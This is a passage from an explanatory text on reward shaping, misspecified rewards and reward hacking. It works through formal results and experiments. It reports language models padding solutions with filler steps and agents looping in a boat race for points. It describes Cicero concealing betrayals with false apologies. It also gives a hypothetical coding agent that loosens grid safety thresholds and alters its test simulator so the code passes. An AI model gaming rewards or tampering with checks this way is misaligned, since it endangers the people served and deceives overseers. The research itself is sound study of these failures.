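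The drawn game in which the agent captured 1.7 points' worth of pieces now earns 0. A queen sacrifice loses the agent 0.5 points at first, but it recovers them by the end of the game, so a sacrifice that leads to a win still earns 1 in total. Potential-based shaping is also safe in self-play, since Bahrpeyma reports a proof by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that it preserves a game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

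Sutton and Barto advised putting knowledge of the pieces into the agent's initial value function. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this has the same effect as shaping for an agent that learns with a table. In the corridor, an agent with shaping and a table of zeros goes right from A, earns 1.1 and raises its entry for that move from 0 to 0.55. An agent without shaping could start with the potentials as its entries, −2 for both actions in A and −1 for both in B. After the same move, its target is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and its entry rises from −2 to −1.45. The change is 0.55 in both cases. If the agents choose actions by comparing the entries for a square, they will keep making the same choices.

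Wiewiora therefore recommends setting the initial values directly when the agent stores its estimates in a table. Shaping is more useful for agents that store their estimates in a neural network, where setting the initial values is harder. Bahrpeyma cautions that the exact equivalence between shaping and setting initial values doesn't automatically apply to these agents.

### A potential can still slow learning down

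Because a potential acts like a set of initial estimates, a misleading potential can send the agent the wrong way for a long time. The theorem covers which policies are optimal, but not how the agent behaves before it finds one. If a robot's potential is the negative of its straight-line distance to a door, the robot may spend many episodes in a dead end beside the door. A physical robot may also damage itself or its surroundings there.

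Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's initial value estimates are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using each square's true optimal value as its potential. The best action in any square then earned exactly 0 and every other action earned less, so the agent only had to find the action that earned 0. When all entries in its value table started at 1 or at −1, the agent hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took a long time to become reliable, and starting them at 0.01 fixed that.

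If an agent's entries start at 1, every action turns out worse than its entry predicted, so the agent has to try them all, sometimes repeatedly. If the entries start at −1, a slightly bad action can look better than the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it.

Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, which shifts the reward for ordinary steps to suit the initial estimates. The constant also changes the reward for the final step, so it can distort early learning about endings. The method therefore works less well when episodes are short or when some endings are much better than others.

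The size of the potential also matters. With a potential of 99 just before the line, the boat's last step earns 50 − 99 = −49 points. The theorem still holds, because the boat collected those 99 points earlier. But an agent whose table starts with all zeros would at first learn to avoid the line. For such an agent, Müller and Kudenko show that the potential should stay between zero and the reward for reaching the goal. If the boat's potential runs from 0 to 40, the last step earns about 10 points.

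Some designers change the potential during training, for instance as the agent's estimates improve. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) guides the shaping with a model that interprets images. Bahrpeyma explains that a changing potential is safe if each step subtracts the old state's potential as it was when the agent left and adds the new state's potential as it was when the agent arrived. Many agents store steps and learn from them again later. If the program updates only the new state's potential in a stored step, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee no longer holds.

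### Shaping a faulty reward

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the written reward, including any that the designer didn't want. If the designer adds the course potential to the boat's reward but leaves the target points in, circling still earns 300 and racing 50. Shaping might also help the agent find the lagoon sooner.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, deliberately combined shaping with a faulty reward. A simulated robot had to carry dirt to a bin, but its reward depended on a sensor that couldn't distinguish a clean square from one where the robot had covered the dirt with a rug. Random exploration rarely earned a reward, so Osei added a potential equal to the negative distance to the robot's next objective, such as the nearest dirt. The trained robot covered two patches of dirt and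 delivered none to the bin.

Osei writes that shaping of this form can't itself introduce a new gap between the written reward and the intended one. That is true of the optimal policies if the potential is zero when the episode ends, but shaping can still affect what the robot learns during training. The potential led the robot to the dirt, which it could cover with a single action. Delivering the dirt took a longer sequence of actions that the robot was much less likely to discover by chance.

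### Step rewards for language models

A language model solving a mathematics problem writes many steps before its answer, so a reward for the answer alone is sparse. One kind of shaping uses a *process reward model*, a second model that scores each step for correctness.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added these scores to the reward for a correct answer. The model learned to write large numbers of short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. The process reward model gave one such step a score of only 0.12, but that was still positive, so every extra step raised the total. One solution reached a return of 146. Gao and colleagues tried two repairs, with these results for a small model on a standard set of mathematics problems:

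| Reward in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Plus step scores | 11.2% |
| Plus step scores with an upper limit of zero | 30.3% |
| Plus differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| Plus both repairs | 31.4% |

The figure for unrepaired step scores comes from early in training, before the results got even worse. The first repair subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so extra steps can't increase the total reward. The second gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. When these differences are added, all the later scores cancel, so the total equals the first step's score however many steps follow.

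The second repair resembles potential-based shaping but doesn't have the same guarantee, because the model chooses its first step and keeps the score for it. In these experiments a correct answer earned 5 points and a step score could add at most 1. A model could therefore gain by choosing an opening that raised the first score from 0 to 1, even if it lowered the chance of a correct answer by almost 20 percentage points. This is still far better than an unlimited total. On this model, the best combination beat the plain reward by less than one point, so the repairs mostly prevented harm, but Gao and colleagues found improvements on nearly all the other models they tested.

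Later studies found the same padding, as well as solutions with far too few steps, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). Another survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), describes a fix that scores a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum, so adding filler steps can't raise the total score. The survey recommends frequent rewards to keep the intermediate steps on course, but warns that each shaping term gives the model something new to exploit.

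Language models can also learn the CoastRunners loop. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models of four sizes on a small text version of a boat race that gives points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned a reward of about 22, while a hidden score for completing laps stayed near 0.

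Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration, because the models never tried a full lap during training. The reward also seems to have contributed. In their results, a much larger model that completed laps without this training had a hidden score of 48 but a reward of only 24, hardly more than the models that went back and forth. Even a model that had tried a lap would have gained little by switching. A potential based on progress around the track would have taken away the points for an arrow whenever the boat stepped back.

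Some newer shaping rewards for agents that use software tools can only subtract points. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) rewards an agent for good working habits, such as repeatedly fixing a program and testing it again, and relies partly on a language model to judge them. An agent could fool the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything. The method therefore subtracts a point for behaviour such as repeating the same action in a row and never adds one, so the agent can't gain from this part of the reward.

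*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) scores individual tokens with a version of the model that has access to extra information. More frequent rewards make it easier to identify which part of a long episode helped, but the theorem covers them only if they take the form of potential differences.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) does use that form. Its potential depends on the whole history of the interaction, because a language model's latest message alone doesn't show how far the task has progressed. The paper requires the potential to be zero at the end and the shaping reward to use the same discount factor as the return. The second condition is easy to miss when training doesn't discount. If the corridor robot's designer kept 0.9 in the shaping formula but added up rewards without discounting, each round trip between A and B would earn 1.1 − 0.8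 = 0.3 points. The robot could then earn more from 41 round trips than the 12.1 points it would get for going straight to C.

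## The written reward and the intended one

The *written reward* is the reward function that a training program uses. The *intended reward* is the function that would rank behaviours as the designer does. Researchers usually call them the proxy reward and the true reward. Outside experiments, the intended reward rarely exists as code, because a designer who had it would train on it.

A written reward is *misspecified* if it ranks some behaviours differently from the intended reward. Two rewards can use different numbers and still give the same ranking, as a chess reward of +2 for a win and −2 for a loss does when compared with +1 and −1. An agent is *reward hacking* when it scores highly on the written reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A misspecified reward doesn't always lead to reward hacking.

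In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) compares a misspecified reward to the wish of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter.

Designers sometimes misspecify a reward knowingly. In the computer game NetHack, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. As Dharna and colleagues recount, agents succeed so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for success alone. Researchers therefore often use the game's score, which also counts killed monsters and collected gold. In a 2021 contest, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters repeatedly.

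### Two agents in a pit

An agent may do something unwanted because the written reward is flawed or because the agent learned badly. In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) produced the same unwanted behaviour both ways by changing one number.

The agent moves on a 5-by-5 grid. It starts in one corner, and the goal is in the opposite corner, eight steps away. Two squares are pits, and the nearer one is four steps from the start. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, falling into a pit loses 10, and either one ends the episode. Every other step loses 0.1 points. The agent learns with a table of estimates, as the corridor robot did, and γ is 0.95.

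Jueng then changed the reward for falling into a pit, first to +5 and then to +20. In both cases the trained agent walked into a pit in all ten training runs. The returns from the start square explain the difference:

| Policy | Pit −10 (original) | Pit +5 | Pit +20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 6.38 | 6.38 | 6.38 |
| Walk to the nearest pit | −8.86 | 4.00 | 16.86 |
| Wander forever on safe squares | −2 | −2 | −2 |

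When the pit's reward is +20, falling into the pit is the optimal policy, so the agent learned correctly from a bad reward. When it is +5, the goal is worth 2.38 points more than the pit, but the agent failed to learn this because the pit is closer and ends the episode, so it kept falling in before it could find the goal. The optimal policy switches from the goal to the pit when the pit's reward passes 7.774.

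The two cases need different fixes. With +5, the designer could start some episodes next to the goal so that the agent learns the goal's value. With +20, better exploration would only make the agent more certain about the pit. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking.

Jueng calls the +5 case an exploration failure and not a misspecified reward. That is right about the optimal policy, but the edited reward still ranks suboptimal policies wrongly. The original reward ranks wandering above the pit, and the edited one reverses them. An agent that switches from wandering to the pit raises its return from −2 to 4 under the edited reward, but under the original its return would fall from −2 to −8.86. This reversal contributed to the outcome, since the same algorithm reliably found the goal under the original reward.

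On a small grid, a program can calculate the optimal policy exactly and compare it with the one the agent learned. This is impossible in most real tasks, but the designer can often do a rougher check by writing a policy that does the task, even clumsily, and scoring it with the written reward. If this policy scores higher than the trained agent, training failed to find a better policy. If it scores lower, the reward favours the unwanted behaviour over at least this way of doing the task, though a more skilful way might still outscore the agent.

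### Simulator bugs and welcome surprises

An agent can also exploit a mistake in the simulator. Dharna and colleagues distinguish this problem from a flawed reward signal. A designer repairs a flawed reward by changing what the agent earns points for, but if the environment has glitches or missing constraints, the designer has to fix the environment itself.

Agents trained on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II exploited a flaw in the reward and then one in the simulator. The designers of the battles rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including the units' shields. One kind of unit regrows its shield over time, and the agents learned to let these units recover and then damage them again instead of destroying them. Regrowing shields are an ordinary rule of StarCraft, so the fault lay in the reward. After the designers closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

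Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between a faulty reward and a faulty environment fuzzy, because the two together define the task. If AlphaZero had been able to make illegal moves, for example, the fault could have been in the environment for allowing them or in the reward for not penalising them.

Surprising behaviour isn't necessarily a fault. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol that some watching players took for an operator's mistake. The move was a shoulder hit, which players learn to make on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players have since studied the idea. The poker program Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars when the pot held only 100 or 200. Professionals had associated such bets with bad players, but many later adopted them. The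 designers of both programs wanted them to win, and these moves helped them do so.

The test is therefore whether the intended reward ranks the behaviour highly, and designers may not have decided that in advance. Meta built Cicero, a program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, to send messages that matched its real plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero stopped writing to players it was about to betray. After a move that would annoy an ally, it often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time. Whether this was good play or a breach of the honesty rule depends on how much honesty the designers wanted, and they may not have decided that until they saw the behaviour.

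### Hackable pairs of rewards

In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of when two reward functions can come apart. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the other. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Otherwise, the pair is *unhackable*. A pair can be unhackable even if two policies have equal returns under one reward and different returns under the other.

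Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three equally, so the intended reward is 1 point per room. If the written reward gives a point only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. If the written reward gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the robot never earns more by cleaning fewer rooms, though it may still leave the kitchen dirty.

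Ignoring small differences can also be safe. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points to the owner, and the written reward gives 1 point for each. Any two rooms are worth more than any one, so the pair of rewards is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points, the pair becomes hackable, because the attic and bedroom together earn more written reward than the kitchen alone but are worth only 2.5 points to the owner.

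So far the robot has either cleaned a room or not. If it can also choose at random, the examples that were safe no longer are. In one of them, the written reward gives points for only the attic and the bedroom. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else earns 1 point on each reward. A robot that cleans the attic nine times out of ten and always cleans the kitchen earns 0.9 on the written reward and 1.9 on the intended one. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the written return and lowers the intended one.

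Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Their result covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and all policies that give each action a fixed probability in each state. A pair of rewards is unhackable on this set only in two cases:

- one of the rewards gives every policy the same return, or
- both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Their paper's abstract mentions only the exception for a constant reward, but the theorem also makes one for rewards that rank policies identically. This second exception matters in practice because it covers doubling a reward and potential-based shaping that handles the end of the episode correctly.

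### Why almost every pair is hackable

The proof depends on a simple fact about returns. Let F(s, a) be the number of times a policy is expected to take action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then

J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. The return is linear in these visit counts. If the robot cleans the kitchen twice as often, it earns twice as many points for the kitchen.

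With two rooms, one can draw the argument on a square. Let x be the probability that the robot cleans the kitchen and y the probability that it cleans the attic, so every policy is a point in the square. Suppose the intended return is x + y, but the written return is 2x + y because the designer overvalued the kitchen.

| Policy | x | y | Intended return | Written return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
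| After | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.55 |

The intended return is constant along a line of slope −1 through the starting point, and the written return is constant along a line of slope −2 through the same point. A wedge of points between these lines has a higher written return and a lower intended one than the starting point. If the designer had overvalued the kitchen by only 1%, the wedge would be much thinner but would still exist. It disappears only if the two lines coincide and both returns rise on the same side, which means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. If one reward gives every policy the same return, it has no such line.

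Longer tasks are harder to draw, because changing what the agent does early on alters which states it reaches later. Skalse and colleagues show that the designer still faces the same problem. If a policy gives every action some probability, small changes to those probabilities can move the visit counts in every possible direction, including into the wedge, where the written reward rises and the intended one falls.

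For the same reason, it doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the written reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Both sets still leave room to move in every direction. In the square, going from x = 0.97 and y = 0.99 to x = 0.98 and y = 0.975 raises the written return by 0.005 and lowers the intended one by 0.005.

### Finite sets of policies

Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies does help. If the robot in the square can't randomise, it has four policies:

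| Policy | Intended return | Written return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean neither room | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean both | 2 | 3 |

The written reward breaks a tie but reverses no ranking, so the pair is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward and any finite list of policies, a second reward exists that forms an unhackable pair with the first, provided that at least two of the policies differ in their visit counts. This second reward does not rate all the policies equally, and its ranking differs from the first reward's.

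In the example, the reward starts at 2 points for the kitchen and 1 for the attic, and the kitchen's points slowly fall. At 0.5 points, the kitchen ranks below the attic, which reverses the original order. Before reaching 0.5, the kitchen's reward must pass through 1 point, where the two rooms tie. At exactly that value, the new reward differs from the old one without contradicting it.

Designers would often like a simpler version of the intended reward, one that treats some differently ranked policies as equal but adds no new distinctions, though this is possible less often. In an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 strict rankings of the policies. For each of these 12, a simplified reward could tie only one of the six pairs of policies without making all four equal.

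A finite list of policies also protects less than it appears to, because a policy-gradient agent passes through the stochastic policies inside the square during training. The guarantee for deterministic policies applies only if the designer makes the agent's choices deterministic after training.

### What hackability predicts

The robot in the square shows that the theorem can imply little about training. The two rewards are a hackable pair, yet cleaning both rooms is the best policy under both, so an agent that fully maximised the written reward would do exactly what the owner wants.

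Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, though the danger is only that the written reward rises while the intended one falls. A dishwashing robot's pair of rewards counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change while leaving the plates dirty, but no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that future definitions should ignore tiny losses and weight each pair of policies by how likely training is to encounter it.

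They nevertheless conclude that reward functions learned from human feedback are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". Hackability follows from the theorem, since a learned reward will hardly ever match the intended ranking perfectly. The claim about safety also assumes that training will find a harmful change and that the harm will be large. They note that practitioners had so far usually avoided reward hacking with some care.

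### A little reward for a mere means

How much harm a small error does depends on the environment. Marklund and colleagues built one where a slight error leads to the worst possible policy. It has three states, which they call the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. One can picture them as stages of a hospital robot's work:

- Waiting for an order, with a reward of 0. At each step the robot has a small probability ε of getting one and moving on.
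- Standing at the ward door with the medicine, with a reward of −1. The robot can stay there or move on.
- Delivering, with a large reward M. Afterwards the robot goes back to waiting.

Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step. Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. In every 102 steps, a robot that always moves on waits for 100, is at the door for one and delivers for one, so it averages (100 − 1)/102 = 0.97 points a step. A robot that stays at the door forever averages −1, the lowest average any policy can get.

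Suppose the designer values getting to the door and gives a reward of M/20, or 5 points, for being there. The reward for delivering is still 100. A robot that always moves on averages (5 + 100)/102 = 1.03 points, while one that stays at the door averages 5. The optimal robot therefore gets its first order, carries the medicine to the door and stays there forever.

A delivery is worth twenty times as much, but it commits the robot to a long wait. Marklund and colleagues calculate when staying becomes optimal. If waiting earns 0, the reward at the door has to exceed εM/(1 + ε), where M is the reward for delivering. With ε = 0.01 this is 0.99 points, less than 1% of M. If orders were common, with ε = 0.5, the door reward would have to exceed about 33 points to cause the same failure. Their example reward of M/20 causes it only when ε is below 1/19.

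The means doesn't have to get an arbitrary bonus. Marklund and colleagues consider a written reward that mixes the intended reward with the value function. Relative to waiting, the values in this example are:

| State | Intended reward | Value | 97% reward, 3% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the door | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Delivering | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

A robot at the door is one step from delivering, so being at the door has nearly as high a value as delivering. If value makes up 3% of the mixture, the robot gets 1.9 points at the door, above the threshold of 0.99, so it stops delivering. This happens once the share of value passes about 2%. The theorem generalises this to any share of value, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every optimal policy under the written reward earns the minimum average of −1.

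Designers can include value in a reward function unintentionally. One common method of learning a reward function shows people pairs of short clips, asks which they prefer, and fits the function to their answers. The method assumes that people judge only what happens within each clip. If they also consider where each clip leads, they will prefer the robot at the door to the robot in the waiting room. Marklund and colleagues prove that the method learns the value function itself, up to a constant, when every clip is a single step, the comparisons connect all the states, and people judge by reward plus future value.

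The pattern appears in an earlier experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge. The player must climb a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. An agent trained on a reward learned from people stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

Bradley Knox and others suggest a less damaging possibility, that people may judge how good each action is compared with the best available one. A reward based on this comparison keeps the optimal policy, because standing at the door then counts as a mistake at every step. But agents did poorly in Knox's experiments when the learned reward only approximated this quantity.

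Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state example, and they expect that learned rewards will seldom be an exact mixture of reward and value. They predict trouble where the states people really want are hard to revisit, and where some useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. In their hypothetical example, an AI therapist for compulsive handwashing receives reward each time a patient resists the urge for a minute, so it gets no more reward from a patient who is cured and stops coming.

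### Comparing with a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that hardly any realistic reward counts as safe under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Laidlaw and colleagues start their own definition from how designers choose rewards. A designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as human driving, and picks a reward that works well for it. The paper's term for this behaviour is the base policy, and later papers use the term *reference policy*.

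A written reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the intended reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for such a proxy earns a lower intended return than the reference policy.

In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The intended reward is for reducing total commuting time, but the written reward is for average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which let traffic on the motorway flow freely and raised the average speed, but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

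The correlation broke down because the agent created situations that hardly ever occur in normal driving. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for visiting situations much more often than the reference policy does. They measure the difference between the two policies with the *χ² (chi-squared) divergence*. They divide the new policy's share of time in each situation by the reference policy's share and subtract 1. The divergence is the average of these numbers over the new policy's time.

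They prove that the penalty gives a guarantee. If D is the gain in written return over the reference policy, the gain in intended return is at least

(D − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

with each gain in standard deviations of its own reward under the reference policy. If r is 1, the penalty vanishes. The weaker the correlation, the closer the agent has to stay to the reference policy.

The hospital robot is a good test of the formula. Let the reference policy be the robot that always delivers. This robot spends so little time at the door that the written reward with 5 points for the door has a correlation of 0.998 with the intended one. Staying at the door raises the written return by 0.40 standard deviations. But a robot that stays there spends all its time in a state where the reference policy spends 1/102 of its time, so χ² is 101 and the penalty is 0.60. This divergence is large enough to outweigh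 the high correlation. The formula gives −0.20, and the intended return does fall by 0.20 standard deviations.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments. These are the median intended returns over five training runs:

| Environment | Reference policy | Written reward alone | Written reward with χ² penalty | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
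| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Agents trained on the written reward alone always did worse than the reference policy, and adding a penalty for unusual behaviour always made them do better than it. In traffic and insulin dosing, agents trained with the penalty gained around 85% as much as agents trained on the intended reward. In the pandemic simulation they gained only 11% as much, probably because the written reward leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and the penalty can't make up for that omission. For the language model, a larger learned reward served as the intended one.

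In the tomato result, the penalised agent scored even higher than the agent trained on the intended reward itself. No policy can outscore the best policy under the intended reward, so the agent in the last column must have learned imperfectly, like the agent with the +5 pit.

Designers of language models already penalise drift from the original model, but they usually measure drift in the model's choice of actions with the KL divergence rather than χ². The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely an output becomes, while χ² uses the ratio itself. If an output becomes 1,000 times as likely instead of 10 times, the logarithm triples, while the ratio grows a hundredfold.

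Comparing an agent's actions with those of a reference policy can also fail to detect harm. In the insulin simulation, the written reward includes the price of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step acts almost the same as the reference policy, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in actions did not improve on the reference policy in this simulation, whichever divergence the researchers used.

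### What the reference policy decides

Under this definition, an agent that blacks out a town may or may not be reward hacking. Suppose a human operator always ships the 100 MWh that the town needs, sometimes down one line and sometimes split over two. Across these shipments, a penalty on transmission losses is perfectly correlated with the intended reward, so an agent that learns from it to ship nothing is reward hacking. Now suppose the operator sometimes ships only 50 MWh and the designer penalises shipping instead. The smaller shipment gets the higher written reward, so the written reward is negatively correlated with the intended one. An agent that ships nothing in this case is not reward hacking, because the written reward was never a reasonable proxy.

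A poor reference policy is easy to match. If the reference policy for CoastRunners steers at random and never finishes a race, a boat that circles forever does no worse at finishing. The circling therefore doesn't count as hacking, even though most people would say that it is.

The guarantee is also limited to policies that take only actions the reference policy sometimes takes. The reference operator always supplies the town, so the formula can't be applied to the blackout, even though the correlation is perfect. Strictly enforced, the penalty would forbid the blackout, but it would also have forbidden AlphaGo's move if the reference players never made it. The method is most useful when the reference policy is already competent.

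### Training against the worst intended reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the intended reward has a known correlation with the written one. They train the agent to maximise its lowest score across all the rewards that fit this assumption.

The calculation splits the intended reward into two parts. In standard deviations, it equals r times the written reward plus a remainder that has no correlation with it. The written return reveals how the policy does on its own part, and the worst case assumes that the policy does as badly on the remainder as its change in behaviour allows. The guaranteed gain is

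rD − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − D²).

Subtracting D² removes the part of the change already accounted for by the written return. With r = 0.8, D = 1 and χ² = 1.25, this formula guarantees a gain of 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 from the earlier one.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in the same five environments, and competitive returns under the actual intended reward. The worst-case advantage is partly due to training their agents for that case. Their broader test, in the traffic and pandemic simulations, is more informative. They drew 1,000 possible intended rewards for each level of correlation, and their agents had higher average returns and less variation over a wide range of levels.

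Some of the improvement comes from better measurement. Both methods use a second neural network to estimate how much more often the agent visits each situation than the reference policy does. When Liu and colleagues also trained this network longer for the earlier method, that method's worst-case results improved, and its agents spent much less time in situations the reference policy never visits.

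Those situations remain a weak point because the correlation puts no limit on how bad they could be. Liu and colleagues exclude episodes containing them from the worst-case scores and report separately how often they occur.

They also offer a version for designers who know which features matter but not how much weight to give each one. In traffic, these features might be speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The program reports the weights under which the agent would do worst, which shows the designer where the written reward is most vulnerable. This version lost some of its advantage when the intended reward depended on features missing from the list.

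Both methods need a value for r, which nobody can measure without the intended reward. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty by checking the intended return, which is possible only in an experiment. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin dosing. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r yet. If a designer sets r too high, the guarantee may not cover the intended reward.

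## What makes a badly written reward dangerous

Most of the faulty rewards in the earlier sections harmed nobody. A boat circled in a video game, a program paused Tetris, and a town in a thought experiment lost its power. A badly written reward does serious harm only when five conditions hold together:

1. The reward function omits something that people value.
2. The agent can affect the omitted thing.
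3. The agent can earn more reward by sacrificing some of it.
4. Training finds a policy that makes this sacrifice.
5. The harm comes before anyone corrects the policy, or nobody can undo it.

A designer who blocks any one of the five prevents the harm. Here is how they apply to the agent that learned to ship no electricity:

| Condition | In a simulator | On a live grid |
|---|---|---|
| Something valuable is missing from the reward | No points for supplying the town | The same |
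| The agent can affect it | It can cut off simulated customers | Only if it controls the supply and no safety system overrides it |
| Sacrificing it earns more | Shipping nothing scores 0, full supply −100 | The same |
| Training finds the policy | Within four episodes | Just as fast, or already done if the agent trained in a simulator |
| The harm precedes correction | No, the designer restarts the program | Yes, homes and hospitals lose power at once |

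The first four conditions hold in the simulator, but nobody is harmed. On a live grid, the harm depends largely on what the agent controls. If it can only choose which of two lines to use, the same faulty reward can't cause a blackout in the town.

A blackout is easy to notice, and engineers would switch the agent off within minutes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a failure that is harder to notice. An electricity company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs its grid, and the agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and changes the simulator so that the code still passes.

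Suppose the grid used to have 20 short shutdowns a year. The looser thresholds reduce this to 2, but they add a 5% chance each year of a major failure that does as much harm as 1,000 short shutdowns. If the agent loses 1 point for each outage, whatever its size, its expected yearly score improves from −20 to about −2. But the expected yearly harm, measured in short shutdowns, rises from 20 to 2 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 52. The company is more likely than not to go thirteen years without a major failure, and its outage figures will look excellent throughout.

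### Goods that the reward leaves out

Leaving something out of a reward doesn't always lead the agent to damage it. AlphaZero's reward omitted the price of computing power, but its designers had fixed the number of simulations per move, so the agent couldn't use more. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when an omission does cause damage.

In one model, the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Limited resources prevent the agent from raising all of them forever. The reward covers only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world until that reward is as high as it can go.

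One example is a system that recommends content. Its overall value to people is the sum of its advertising revenue, the quality of their engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

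Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and then shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Written reward | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

People gain from every increase in the incomplete reward until all four numbers reach 5, so a designer who tested the system only that far would approve it. After that, further increases make people worse off. As the reward rises by its last 0.14 points, the overall value falls by 1.86.

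The goods omitted from the reward fall to their minimum. As long as any diversity remains, the system can increase its reward by giving some up and using the freed attention for a little more revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result alone needn't be a disaster. In the table, the harm stops when diversity and well-being reach zero.

A reward that omits something valuable can cause unlimited harm if that thing can keep getting worse. Let x be the money a grid company saves and y the state of repair of its lines, where a negative y means a backlog of overdue work. Suppose x + y can be at most 10 and the overall value is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ. The value is about −0.01 when x and y are both 5, −1 when x is 10 and y is 0, and −148 when x is 15 and y is −5. An agent rewarded only for savings will keep neglecting repairs to save more, even though each further saving is worth less and each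 addition to the backlog does more damage.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. They assume that, for any level of overall value, the possible states of the world that reach it form a closed and bounded set. This means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Optimizing any fixed reward that increases with the attributes it covers and omits at least one will then eventually bring the overall value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The choice of learning algorithm makes no difference.

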